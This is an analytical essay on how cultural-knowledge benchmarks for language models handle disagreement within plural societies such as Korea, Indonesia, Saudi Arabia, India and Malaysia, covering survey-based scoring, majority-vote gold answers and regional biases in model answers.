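South Korea has almost no ethnic diversity by the standard index, but Koreans surveyed for KorNAT still disagree widely about pensions, house prices and the courts. These results do not support the claim that social values are "largely shared by local people", which appears in the public introduction to KorNAT by Naver's AI brand, CLOVA (2024).

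### The same score in a plural society

Imagine a country in which one community makes up 70 percent of the population and another makes up 30 percent. A question has two options, A and B. In the majority 90 percent choose A, and in the minority 10 percent do. The national share for A is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The table shows what three models would earn on average, nationally and when scored against each community separately.

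| Model's behaviour | National | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Always answers B | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Answers A 66 percent of the time | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The first model has the highest national score, even though nine in ten members of the minority reject its answer. The third model reproduces the country's actual mix of opinion over many runs, but it scores 0.11 lower than the first.

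This holds for any numbers. If a model chooses option *k* with probability $p_k$, and a share $r_k$ of the population chose that option, its expected score is $\sum_k p_k r_k$. This is a weighted average of the shares, so it cannot exceed the largest share. A model therefore gets the highest SVA or A-SVA by always giving the national modal answer. Scores of this type reward a model for ignoring disagreement, even when the survey records it in full.

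N-SVA avoids this on closely divided questions by giving credit only for "neutral", even if 48 percent agree, 45 percent disagree and 7 percent are neutral. Where two communities of similar size hold opposite views, the gold answer could be one that hardly anyone in either community gives.

The national percentages also don't show whether the disagreement is between communities or within them. If 66 percent of *both* communities chose A, the national figures would be the same, but answering A would be about equally fair to everyone. Lee and colleagues looked for divisions by age and gender using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance was 0.111 between men and women and 0.190 between people in their twenties and those over 60, the widest gap they found. Between the two imaginary communities it would be 0.63.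 So most of the disagreement they measured is within age groups and genders, and a national average doesn't misrepresent any of these groups very badly, but the survey can't support the same conclusion about ethnic groups.

### Comparing whole distributions

Scoring a model on the probability it assigns to each option, rather than on a single reply, removes the advantage of giving the most common answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States. They compared each model's distribution of answers with the public's.

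Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other when moving an answer one step along the scale costs 1. If everyone says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all". (KorNAT's SVA has no such allowance for near misses.) With *N* options, the score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{N - 1}$$

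which reaches 1 only when the two distributions match. On the imaginary question, a model that puts 66 percent on A now scores 1.00 nationally, and one that puts everything on A still scores 0.66.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. Its answers came close to the most common views of American liberals and moderates, with almost unanimous approval of Joe Biden, but real liberals' opinions vary more. A test that compared only the most popular answers would have rated the model as highly representative of Democrats.

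A model can match the national distribution perfectly and still not match either community. The model with 66 percent on A scores 0.76 against the majority and 0.44 against the minority, because a mixture of two communities' answers may describe neither. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no single distribution can match groups that disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans on guns. They call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising models for it indiscriminately.

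### Splitting the answers by community

Supporters of survey-based tests can reasonably reply that a survey keeps each person's answers together with their traits, so researchers can divide the results by group afterwards. A textbook gives only one answer, and nobody can recover from it what the minority would have said. Santurkar and colleagues divided survey results this way for 60 American groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) builds group distributions in the same way to study reward models, which rate other models' replies during training. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gets 4,500 distributions from only 92 questions in three surveys, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the World Values Survey for subgroups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a current model's answers for each demographic group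 with the results that two Korean national surveys publish for that group.

The reply works only if the survey recorded the trait and enough members of each group answered. KorNAT's survey did not record ethnicity. Lee and colleagues publish model scores by age and gender, and the differences are small. PaLM-2's SVA, for example, ranges from 0.312 for men in their twenties to 0.340 for men aged 60 and over. A split by religion would be much less reliable. Of 219 answers to a typical question, about 40 would come from Protestants, 21 from Buddhists and 20 from Catholics. With 21 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 22 percentage points, even before weighting.

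Combining traits leaves even fewer respondents in each group. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) uses 21,055 records from the Korean General Social Survey to give simulated citizens a political orientation by age, sex, region and education. Where fewer than five people share a combination, it uses the regional figure or, failing that, the national one. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a simulation, but in a benchmark it would assign the national answer to the smallest groups, which are the most likely to differ from it.

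Enlarging the whole sample to reach enough people in small communities is expensive. To get 200 answers from a community that makes up 10 percent of the population, a survey without quotas needs about 2,000 answers to every question. Quotas are cheaper, and KorNAT already uses them for age and gender. Researchers in Malaysia could recruit 200 people from each main community, publish the distributions separately, and use weights only to calculate the national total. They would have to decide which communities to list before the first interview.

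## Questions written by local people and from local sources

Benchmark makers can also ask people who live in a country to write the questions. They recruit residents or experts, assign each person topics and a place, and ask for questions with one correct answer and a few wrong ones. Other locals then try the questions, and the makers fix or drop flawed ones. This adds knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks or opinion surveys, such as what an Acehnese groom wears at his waist.

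Four benchmarks built in roughly this way cover three large countries. *IndoCulture* (Koto, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) covers Indonesia, and *SaudiCulture* (Ayash, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2025) covers Saudi Arabia. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) and *DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) both cover India.

| | IndoCulture | SaudiCulture | SANSKRITI | DOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
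| Places | 11 provinces | 5 regions, plus a national set | 28 states and 8 union territories | 18 states |
| Size | 2,429 items | 441 questions | 21,853 questions | 615 objects and customs to guess |
| Contributors | 22 residents | Experts and regional reviewers, number not given | 40 annotators | 260 participants |
| Material | Writers' own knowledge | Online encyclopaedia and experts | Wikipedia, travel and culture websites, a newspaper | Participants' own knowledge |
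| Topics | 12, with 66 subtopics | 8 | 16 | Left open |

### Who counts as local

For IndoCulture, 58 people applied and wrote a few trial items. Koto and colleagues chose two from each province, all of whom had lived there for at least ten years. The writers were between 21 and 35 years old, and 19 of the 22 had a university degree. So the answer marked correct for a question about an Acehnese funeral is what one young resident of Aceh wrote and another confirmed.

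Koto and colleagues report the writers' ages and education but not their ethnicity or religion. This gap matters in a province like North Sumatra, where about 45 percent of people were Batak and a third were Javanese in Indonesia's 2010 census. Users of the benchmark cannot tell whether both writers there were Batak.

Seth and colleagues involved many more people. They first used Karya, a company that offers digital work to poorer Indians, to ask people to name five things that matter to the culture of their state. Then they recruited six new people per state to play a guessing game. They planned to cover 19 states, and the abstract still mentions 19 subcultures, but they got no data from Madhya Pradesh.

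The researchers did not ask participants about demographics, so that they would feel comfortable talking about their identity. The researchers expect a good mix of castes and incomes, partly because they recruited at public universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged groups, but nobody can check this without the data. The survey and the game were both in English, and survey respondents needed at least 12 years of schooling. Six people played the game for Uttar Pradesh, which has more than 200 million inhabitants.

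SANSKRITI's 40 annotators were native and bilingual speakers from various states, but Maji and colleagues divided them into four teams by type of question, not by state. This does not guarantee that anyone from Tripura wrote or checked the questions about Tripura, which makes SANSKRITI the least local of the four benchmarks.

### Where the answers come from

IndoCulture's writers worked from memory. A fixed plan required 150 items from each of them, including 22 on food, 20 on weddings, 12 on religious holidays and 10 on death. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations, and the writers made the two wrong ones by changing an object or an action in the correct one.

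DOSA's game works like Taboo. One player describes something from the survey in up to five sentences without using synonyms, and a partner from the same state has two guesses. To test a model, the researchers give it the same clues and the name of the state, and it also gets two guesses. Seth and colleagues wanted descriptions that locals would give each other. They point out that nobody from southern India would call a dosa "crepe-like", as Wikipedia does.

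The game also showed that the first things people name tend to be famous. Participants agreed that the survey's 267 items were important, but said many of them were popular all over India. After playing, they suggested another 348, and the models were much less accurate on these.

SANSKRITI's annotators wrote questions from text that Maji and colleagues had collected from websites, including Wikipedia, the travel site Holidify and *The Times of India*. Tourism, festivals and history have the most questions, while religion has relatively few. Models have probably read many of the same pages, which may be one reason GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the questions correctly. Koto and colleagues warn about this problem and cite an earlier dataset, also built from online sources, on which ChatGPT scored 92 percent.

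Two more Saudi benchmarks take their answers from other sources. For the *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (2025), Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues had three Saudi annotators write 874 questions from laws, government policies, school curricula and other official material. They explain that norms vary between the country's regions and communities, so they used only those found in official references "to reduce variability". This produces clear gold answers, but it has the same weakness as textbook questions, because the test leaves out variation that still exists among the people.

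The other is Absher, a test of Saudi dialects that Al-Monef, Alhuzali and colleagues (2025) present in *From Words to Proverbs*. They took 3,094 words, phrases and proverbs from an online dictionary and had GPT-4o write six multiple-choice questions about each, 18,564 in all. Because the dictionary covers some regions far more than others, central and western dialects account for 59 percent of the questions. The eastern dialect accounts for 1 percent, or 216 questions based on 36 expressions.

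### What the checks remove

In IndoCulture, the two writers from each province answered each other's questions and could look things up. If their answers differed, Koto and colleagues discarded the item as probably wrong or ambiguous, which removed 361 of the 3,162 items. A round of editing removed another 372, including items where every option was equally valid.

Some of the 361 discarded items were surely mistakes, but an item would also fail if the two writers belonged to communities with different customs. A benchmark for a plural society most needs to record this kind of disagreement, and nobody can now tell how many of the discarded items reflected it. The procedure also explains the human score of 100 percent that Koto and colleagues report, since any item that a local person got wrong had already been removed.

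For SaudiCulture, reviewers from all five regions corrected questions about their own area, and a linguist with a PhD checked the language. Ayash and colleagues do not say how many reviewers there were or how often they disagreed. Alhassoun and colleagues had three annotators review all 874 questions independently. The annotators initially agreed on 86 percent of them and settled the rest by discussion, with a fourth person to break deadlocks.

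Absher is too big for people to check in full. Four native speakers reviewed 600 questions, about 3 percent, and their judgement matched the gold answer 93 percent of the time. If that rate holds throughout, native speakers would disagree with the gold answer to about 1,300 questions, three times as many as SaudiCulture contains.

### Scores by region

Ayash and colleagues tested five models on SaudiCulture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

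| Questions about | Number | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | AceGPT | Fanar | Jais |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 86 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 34 | 39 |
| West | 74 | 66 | 39 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| South | 84 | 56 | 44 | 38 | 26 | 22 |
| East | 67 | 52 | 41 | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Centre | 76 | 51 | 34 | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| North | 54 | 36 | 34 | 28 | 30 | 16 |

Every model did best on the national questions. GPT-4 scored 69 percent on them and averaged about 53 percent across all the regional questions, while Llama scored 64 percent and about 39 percent. The question formats cannot explain the drop, because open-ended questions are harder and make up 60 percent of the national questions but only 44 percent of the regional ones. The topics might explain some of it. More than a third of the national questions are about language and communication, while a third of the regional ones are about food.

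The differences between regions are less certain. With 54 questions, GPT-4's score for the north has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the gap between north and west is probably real, but the gaps between the south, east and centre could be due to chance. The paper also breaks the results down by question format, but two rows in that breakdown exactly repeat others, probably by mistake. Ayash and colleagues attribute the high western scores to the constant flow of pilgrims through Mecca and Medina. A likely reason is that people have written far more about these cities than about the north.

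The same thing happens in Indonesia. About three quarters of IndoCulture's items are specific to one province, meaning that the custom is not common nationally. GPT-4 did worse on these than on the other items in every province:

| Province | Province-specific items (%) | GPT-4 on these (%) | GPT-4 on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 76.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| West Java | 58.0 | 81.7 | 92.6 |
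| Aceh | 70.7 | 73.6 | 93.1 |
| North Sumatra | 83.8 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Central Java | 66.7 | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| Papua | 88.1 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| South Sulawesi | 90.3 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| East Nusa Tenggara | 72.8 | 68.0 | 85.7 |
| South Borneo | 83.7 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| West Sumatra | 74.6 | 63.7 | 85.5 |
| East Java | 69.5 | 63.4 | 87.0 |

Koto and colleagues suggest that Bali does well because of tourism and West Java because it is close to Jakarta. A large population alone doesn't help much, since East Java has about 40 million people and comes last.

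Maji and colleagues chart models' scores by Indian state and report that they struggled with questions about Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura in the north-east, and about Bihar and Jharkhand. The models did better on Delhi, Maharashtra and other places with internationally known cities.

DOSA gives a different ranking of states. On the survey items, GPT-4 guessed 75 percent correctly for Kerala, 71 percent for Jharkhand, 50 percent for Delhi and 22 percent for Chhattisgarh. Jharkhand is second best here but among the weak states in the other benchmark. The difference must be partly due to small numbers, since Chhattisgarh's score is two correct guesses out of nine. But the benchmarks also test different things, and neither provides enough evidence to judge a model's knowledge of Jharkhand.

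All these scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models still do poorly on some local questions. In August 2026, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues published *Beyond Fluency*, a test of 31 questions that native speakers wrote in Saudi dialect. One is about a phrase that literally means "blue the grocery" and is used to tell someone to dash to the shop. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 averaged between 42.7 and 53.1 percent. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues had tried each question on a model beforehand and revised or dropped any that it answered perfectly, and they deducted points for errors. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often current models would fail on ordinary questions.

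### Naming the province

Koto and colleagues gave the models the same items with no location, with "Indonesia" as the location, and with the name of the province. GPT-4 scored 69.1, 71.8 and 75.9 percent. The larger version of Llama 3 scored 68.5, 69.3 and 73.3 percent. The scores of most small models hardly changed, presumably because those models didn't know the local customs.

Naming the province helped GPT-4 more than naming the country, although every item was written in Indonesian and many mention a local dress or dish. The province identifies whose custom the question is about. Its benefit is partly by design, because the writers had to choose wrong options that could be right in another part of Indonesia. Without the province, some items have no single correct answer.

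One question in SaudiCulture asks whether a host may eat with the guests in the north of Saudi Arabia. The gold answer is no, although the practice is generally acceptable in other regions. GPT-4, Fanar and Jais all answered that it was acceptable. If the question had been about Saudi Arabia as a whole, the gold answer would probably have been yes, and an answer based on the northern custom would have been marked wrong.

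One of SANSKRITI's four question types names a custom and asks which Indian state is known for it. GPT-4o got 80 percent of these right, its lowest score. The format treats each custom as belonging to one state. Maji and colleagues, who built SANSKRITI, took care over customs that India shares with other countries, but they describe no such step for customs that several states share. Seth and colleagues found, for example, that Teej, a festival at which women fast for their husbands' long lives, is celebrated mainly in two states, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. The format also leaves out communities that are spread thinly over the whole country, such as India's Christians.

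### Religion, ethnicity and foreign residents

Ayash and colleagues adapted their eight categories from IndoCulture but did not include its topics of religious holidays and socio-religious life. Some questions do involve religion, such as one about a family gathering before Ramadan, but neither the categories nor the published examples deal with religious minorities. Shia Muslims are roughly a tenth of Saudi citizens by most estimates, and live mainly in the east. One of the examples is about the sea songs of Qatif, a mostly Shia city, but it does not cover the religious differences between many of the city's residents and most other Saudis.

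Foreign residents are missing too, although they were about 42 percent of Saudi Arabia's population in the 2022 census. The Saudi-Alignment Benchmark's category on norms for visitors tests whether a model knows how non-citizens should behave in the kingdom. It doesn't test knowledge of how the millions of South Asians, Egyptians and Filipinos who live there eat, marry or celebrate.

IndoCulture covers religion better, because Indonesia's provinces differ in faith. Bali is mostly Hindu, and East Nusa Tenggara is mostly Catholic, so questions on religious holidays in these provinces probably cover Hindu and Catholic practice. But they would still leave out Balinese Muslims. The Hindu and Catholic questions also can't be scored separately, because no label identifies them.

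Some questions concern a particular ethnic group, but the scores are not broken down by ethnicity. One question asks where a pregnant woman of the Korowai, a people of Papua, should stay. Another, for North Sumatra, asks whether two colleagues whose mothers share a clan name may marry. Clan names are a Batak custom, and most of the Javanese, who make up a third of the province, have none. A well-informed reader will recognise that the question is about the Batak, but the answer counts towards the score for "North Sumatra".

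Testing models in local languages would come closer to covering individual ethnic groups. *LoraxBench* (2025) does this for 20 Indonesian languages and includes cultural questions. However, experts translated its content from existing Indonesian-language datasets, so speakers of the 20 languages did not choose the questions.

### Are these countries "relatively homogeneous"?

Hew and colleagues built MyCulture, a Malaysian benchmark, mainly because they think existing country-specific benchmarks fall short in multi-ethnic, multi-religious societies. They cite KULTURE Bench, IndoCulture and SaudiCulture as examples and write that such benchmarks "tend to focus on relatively homogeneous cultural contexts".

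The description is fair for KULTURE Bench, at least on ethnicity, but wrong for IndoCulture. Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups, and by the census shares above, even North Sumatra alone has higher ethnic fractionalisation than all of Malaysia. Koto and colleagues chose their provinces because the people there differ in ethnicity, language and religion, and three quarters of the items describe customs that are not national.

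SaudiCulture is harder to classify. Saudi Arabia has low fractionalisation values, but 355 of the benchmark's 441 questions each concern one of five regions. GPT-4's score ranges from 36 to 66 percent across those regions, so the benchmark does not test a uniform culture. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) criticises the similar but broader assumption that all Arabs share one culture.

These benchmarks treat each region as homogeneous, which is not quite what Hew and colleagues claimed. A question about Aceh or northern Saudi Arabia has one gold answer for everyone who lives there, and neither benchmark has scores by ethnic group or religion. Dividing a country by region helps where communities live apart, as Balinese Hindus and Acehnese Muslims do. It helps much less where they live in the same neighbourhoods, as Malays, Chinese and Indians do in Kuala Lumpur. IndoCulture's design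 would therefore not work well for Malaysia, because Malaysia's communities are more mixed, not because Indonesia is less diverse.

### Five people per country

Hew and colleagues also criticise BLEnD and CulturalBench, two tests that cover many countries, as "monocultural at the national level".

In *BLEND* (2024), Myung, Lee and colleagues ask the same 500 everyday questions, such as what preschool children commonly have as a snack, about 16 countries and regions. Five people from each place answer them. All are native speakers of the chosen language and, except for those from North Korea, have spent over half their lives in that place. The researchers found most of them through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and recruited directly in eight places where this was not possible, including South Korea, Ethiopia and Assam.

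Five people is a small group to represent a plural society. If they were a random sample, there would be a 59 percent chance ($0.9^5$) that none of them came from a community with 10 percent of the population. In practice, the language requirement can exclude far larger groups. Ethiopia's answers come from native Amharic speakers, but in the 2007 census only about 29 percent of Ethiopians had Amharic as their mother tongue, fewer than had Oromo.

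The scoring is more lenient than in most benchmarks. Each of the five people who answer a question can give up to three answers, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. An answer based on a minority custom can therefore earn full credit, provided that one of the five mentioned it. The five often disagree. On average, 3.16 of them gave the most common answer to a question.

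The description "monocultural at the national level" is also not quite accurate for BLEnD. It has separate answers for Indonesia and West Java, and it covers Assam and Northern Nigeria rather than India and Nigeria as a whole. Myung and colleagues found that Indonesia and West Java were among the pairs with the most similar answers, so separating them made less difference than one might expect. The criticism still holds within each place, because BLEnD does not divide its scores by community.

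CulturalBench, by Chiu and colleagues, has 1,227 human-written questions about 45 regions, mostly countries. Five people checked each question. Each region has an average of 27 questions across 17 topics, or fewer than two per topic. If a model answers half of a country's 27 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Dividing those questions among the country's communities would make the margin for each community even larger.

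## How one correct answer is fixed, and the test case of India

Five people asked the same question often give different answers. A benchmark with one correct answer per question needs a rule for turning those answers into one, and in a plural society that rule determines how the benchmark handles questions on which communities differ.

Someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing before counting votes, and grouping replies more broadly makes people appear to agree more. In BLEnD, reviewers from each country treated "go to bed" and "sleep" as one answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and place. It merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" apart.

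### Votes and thresholds

The simplest rule is to take the most common answer. Myung and colleagues do this for BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, so two matching replies out of five can be enough if the other three all differ. They drop a question if no two people from a country agree. They also drop it for every country if someone in any country said the question did not apply to their culture.

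AlKhamissi and colleagues name six benchmarks that use majority votes as ground truth, including NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries. They object that majority voting treats disagreement as noise, whereas anthropologists regard it as a normal part of culture.

A consensus threshold is stricter. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) accepts an option as a gold answer only if at least four of five people choose it. People may choose several options, and 142 questions have more than one gold answer (both chopsticks and spoons can be right for China). In the larger version of the benchmark, this threshold cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

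Some pipelines resolve labelling disagreements by default, without anyone deciding which label is correct. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a benchmark in six languages. Two people labelled each prompt, and a third pass settled some of their disagreements. When a disagreement did not get a third pass, the pipeline kept the first person's label 98.7 percent of the time. Such cases made up 10.6 percent of all prompts and 16.5 percent of the Arabic ones, and they cannot be identified from the released labels.

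### What deletion removes

Suppose that 70 percent of a country belongs to one community and 30 percent to another, and that each has its own wedding dish. A benchmark maker asks five people at random and requires four to agree. The chance that at least four of them name the majority's dish is

$$5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.528$$

and the same sum for the minority's dish gives 0.031. So the majority's dish becomes the gold answer 53 percent of the time and the minority's 3 percent of the time. In the remaining 44 percent of cases, the maker deletes the question.

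A question about a dish that everybody serves always passes. If the maker starts with 500 such questions and 500 about differences between the communities, about 220 are lost, all from the second group. Among the roughly 280 left in that group, the majority's answer is the gold answer about 94 percent of the time.

A simple majority vote would delete no questions here, but it would make the majority's dish the gold answer 84 percent of the time. A higher threshold would overrule the minority less often but delete more questions. No threshold avoids both problems as long as each question has one gold answer for the whole country.

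Deletion also removes badly worded questions, but neither a vote nor the cross-check between IndoCulture's two writers can distinguish a bad question from a good one that groups within a country answer differently. Chiu and colleagues found a way to do so for questions about Welsh customs, which had failed the first check mostly because respondents from elsewhere in the United Kingdom said they did not know the answer. They then put these questions to people living in Wales. They could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because the recruitment platform, Prolific, did not let them select such specific groups in most other places.

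### Keeping a record of disagreement

Researchers who collect judgements about texts ran into the same problem earlier. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares individual annotators with the majority vote and finds that 27 of 82 agreed only weakly with it on whether a text expresses disgust. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of such work, recommends keeping the distribution of labels, much as survey-based benchmarks keep the distribution of answers.

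Some newer culture benchmarks partly account for disagreement among the people who check their items. *Macaron* (2026) had three local people check each item. When they disagreed, it used the majority's answer but flagged the item for review, and it revised the item if most of the checkers found it wrong or ambiguous. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know if a norm is universal or specific to a culture, keeps norms that get at least two of three votes and publishes every vote. Only 85 of its 3,323 norms have a split vote, but this count excludes norms that the filter had already removed.

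Ousidhoum and colleagues avoid some disputes by separating respondents by language. Their short-answer questions about Singapore come in separate English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil sets, each answered by at least five native speakers. Language roughly follows ethnicity there, so a question can have one gold answer for Malays and another for Tamils.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates whether a group shares one set of answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) likens this to working out a test's answer key while grading the people who took it. In the version that Pothugunta and Lalor use, the researcher first correlates each pair of respondents' answers across all the questions. The main pattern in these correlations gives each person a "competence" score, which is high for people who answer as most others do. The consensus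 answer is the average reply, weighted by competence, and a stronger main pattern indicates more consensus.

This method can also hide a minority. Suppose 80 percent of respondents give one set of answers and 20 percent give another, with no correlation between the two. The main pattern would be four times as strong as the second. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least three to one as evidence of a single culture, so the researcher would conclude that there is only one. Everyone in the minority would have a competence of zero, and the majority's answers would become the consensus. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that high competence means closeness to the majority, not better knowledge. Other versions of the theory allow several sets of consensus answers, which suits a plural society better.

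### INDICA: the same questions in five regions

In *Common to Whom?* (January 2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues directly measured disagreement among the regions of India. For their benchmark, INDICA, they asked people across the country the same questions, whereas SANSKRITI and DOSA cover the customs of particular states.

The makers took eight domains of everyday life from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a standard classification in anthropology, and divided them into 39 topics. They wrote a few questions for each topic, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and edited the results down to 611 questions.

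They then recruited five people through Prolific in each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central). All 25 had spent more than half their lives in their region. Each person answered every question in their own words, and every question began "In your region". Each person filled in 41 forms, which took 20 to 67 minutes each, or about 14 to 46 hours in total.

An answer became a region's gold answer if at least four of the five people gave it. GPT-4o first marked which replies matched, and two of the researchers checked every case. They changed 7.6 percent of these labels but never disagreed with each other, perhaps because both could see GPT-4o's label.

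A question stayed in the benchmark if at least one region had a gold answer, and regions without one were marked "N/A". This left 515 questions with 1,630 regional gold answers. The other 96 questions were deleted because no region reached four out of five. This rule is less strict than CulturalBench's because it keeps questions on which regions contradict each other.

Some of the published examples:

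| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| Auspicious fabrics for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | N/A | Silk | Silk |
| When shops most often give discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Tinted car windows | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

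Another question is about games at the harvest festival. The answer from southern India is jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a running bull, and the answer from central India is kite flying.

### Agreement on 52 questions

All five regions have a gold answer for 132 of the 515 questions, and all five answers match for 52 of these. That is 39.4 percent of the 132, but only 10 percent of the 515. The other 383 questions lack a gold answer from at least one region, so they can't be compared across all five. The paper's abstract says that 39.4 percent "of questions" have agreement across all regions, without mentioning the smaller base, so a reader could easily conclude that the regions contradict each other on the other 60 percent.

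The percentages for each domain use all the questions in that domain as the base:

| Domain | Questions | All five regions agree | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6 |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6 |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8 |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0 |
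| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8 |

The order makes sense, since national rules govern much of the traffic, while most festivals have regional forms. Agreement varies fairly little from one pair of regions to another. North and Central India agree most often, on 68.3 percent of the questions for which both have a gold answer, and South and East India least often, on 60.1 percent.

### Chance and strict matching

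With only five people in each region, one unusual respondent uses up all the disagreement that the threshold allows. Suppose that 80 percent of all Indians, in every region alike, would give the same answer to a question. The chance that at least four of five people in a region give it is

$$5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.737$$

and the chance that this happens in all five regions is $0.737^5$, or about 0.22. So a custom that does not vary by region at all, and that four in five people follow, would get a full set of gold answers only 22 percent of the time. The result is very sensitive to the share of people who agree:

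| Share giving the same answer everywhere | One region reaches four of five | All five regions do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 89% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |

INDICA's regions had a gold answer 53 percent of the time across all 611 questions. Sampling noise can therefore explain many of the missing gold answers, and a missing answer is not evidence that a region differs from the rest.

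The conflicts are much harder to explain by chance. On 80 questions, all five regions have a gold answer, but the answers do not all match. If the split between two answers were the same in every region, small panels would sometimes settle on different ones by chance. But even the split that produces the most conflicts, roughly 70 to 30, would do so on only about 8 of 611 questions.

Strict matching also causes some of the conflicts. Madhusudan and colleagues count two regions as agreeing only if their answers describe exactly the same practice, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" conflict. In the question about gifts, three of the five regions named some form of jewellery, including bangles. GPT-4o, which was told to accept any shared element as a match, found agreement across all five regions on 71 percent of the 106 questions checked. Human reviewers reduced this to 46 percent, and reduced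 agreement between pairs of regions from 88 to 59 percent.

Which standard is better depends on the use. It isn't a mistake for a chatbot to recommend silk for a celebration in Chennai, but describing jallikattu as a local custom in Bhopal would be one. Even by GPT-4o's looser standard, the regions' answers conflict on 29 percent of the questions in that check, far more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore supports real regional differences on somewhere between 30 and 60 percent of the questions for which every region has a clear answer, but not a precise figure for Indian culture as a whole.

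### How models did when the question named a region

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. In the first test, the question named the region and the model replied in one sentence. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the reply with the region's gold answer and gave it 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Each of the eight models answered all 1,630 questions 30 times.

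Between 13.4 and 20.9 percent of replies were fully correct. With partial credit, the models scored between 49.5 and 52.6 percent. Scores hardly varied by region.

The share of fully correct replies is low partly because of the marking rules. The judge had to mark a reply as only partly correct if it added anything to the gold answer, even something accurate. For example, the gold answer for the ornaments that men in Central India wear every day is rings. Qwen3-VL mentioned a chain, a wristwatch and sometimes a ring, and got half a point. The researchers examined 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in 89 the only fault was extra content.

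Only 10.6 to 17.8 percent of replies were outright wrong. This does not prove that the models know India's regions well, since a reply that lists everything Indians wear will usually include the gold answer. But the test cannot distinguish a model that lacks regional knowledge from one that adds true details, so the figure of 13.4 to 20.9 percent is a poor estimate of how much the models know.

### How models did when it did not

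The second test used 79 multiple-choice questions to which the regions had given at least three different answers. The prompt mentioned India but no region, and each option was the gold answer of one or more regions. If a model chose an option that several regions shared, those regions split the credit.

On average, the models chose Central Indian answers 1.37 times as often as random choice would, and North Indian answers 1.21 times as often. The figure was 0.88 for the South, 0.82 for the East and 0.73 for the West. All eight models favoured Central and North India.

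Madhusudan and colleagues suggest three causes. First, Hindi, the main language of the North and Centre, dominates Indian-language text on the web, while languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada have 10 to 100 times less. Second, tokenisation, which cuts text into pieces before a model processes it, breaks words in less common languages into smaller and less meaningful fragments, so models learn less from the little text there is. Third, Hindi-language media and Bollywood films shape how people in India and abroad imagine the country.

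These are reasonable guesses, but the researchers tested none of them. The third doesn't fit the results well. The paper places Bollywood in North and Central India, but the industry is based in Mumbai, on the west coast, and the West is the region models chose least. Hindi films may still depict northern customs more often than those of Mumbai's state.

The size of the bias is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Its significance test treats the 30 runs of each question as independent. If a model always chose the same answer to a question, the other 29 runs would add no information, and the test statistic would be 30 times too large. The highest value, 209 for Qwen3-VL, would then fall to 7.0, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. The models' answers probably varied somewhat, so the correct values lie between these extremes. The agreement among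 eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they answered the same 79 questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

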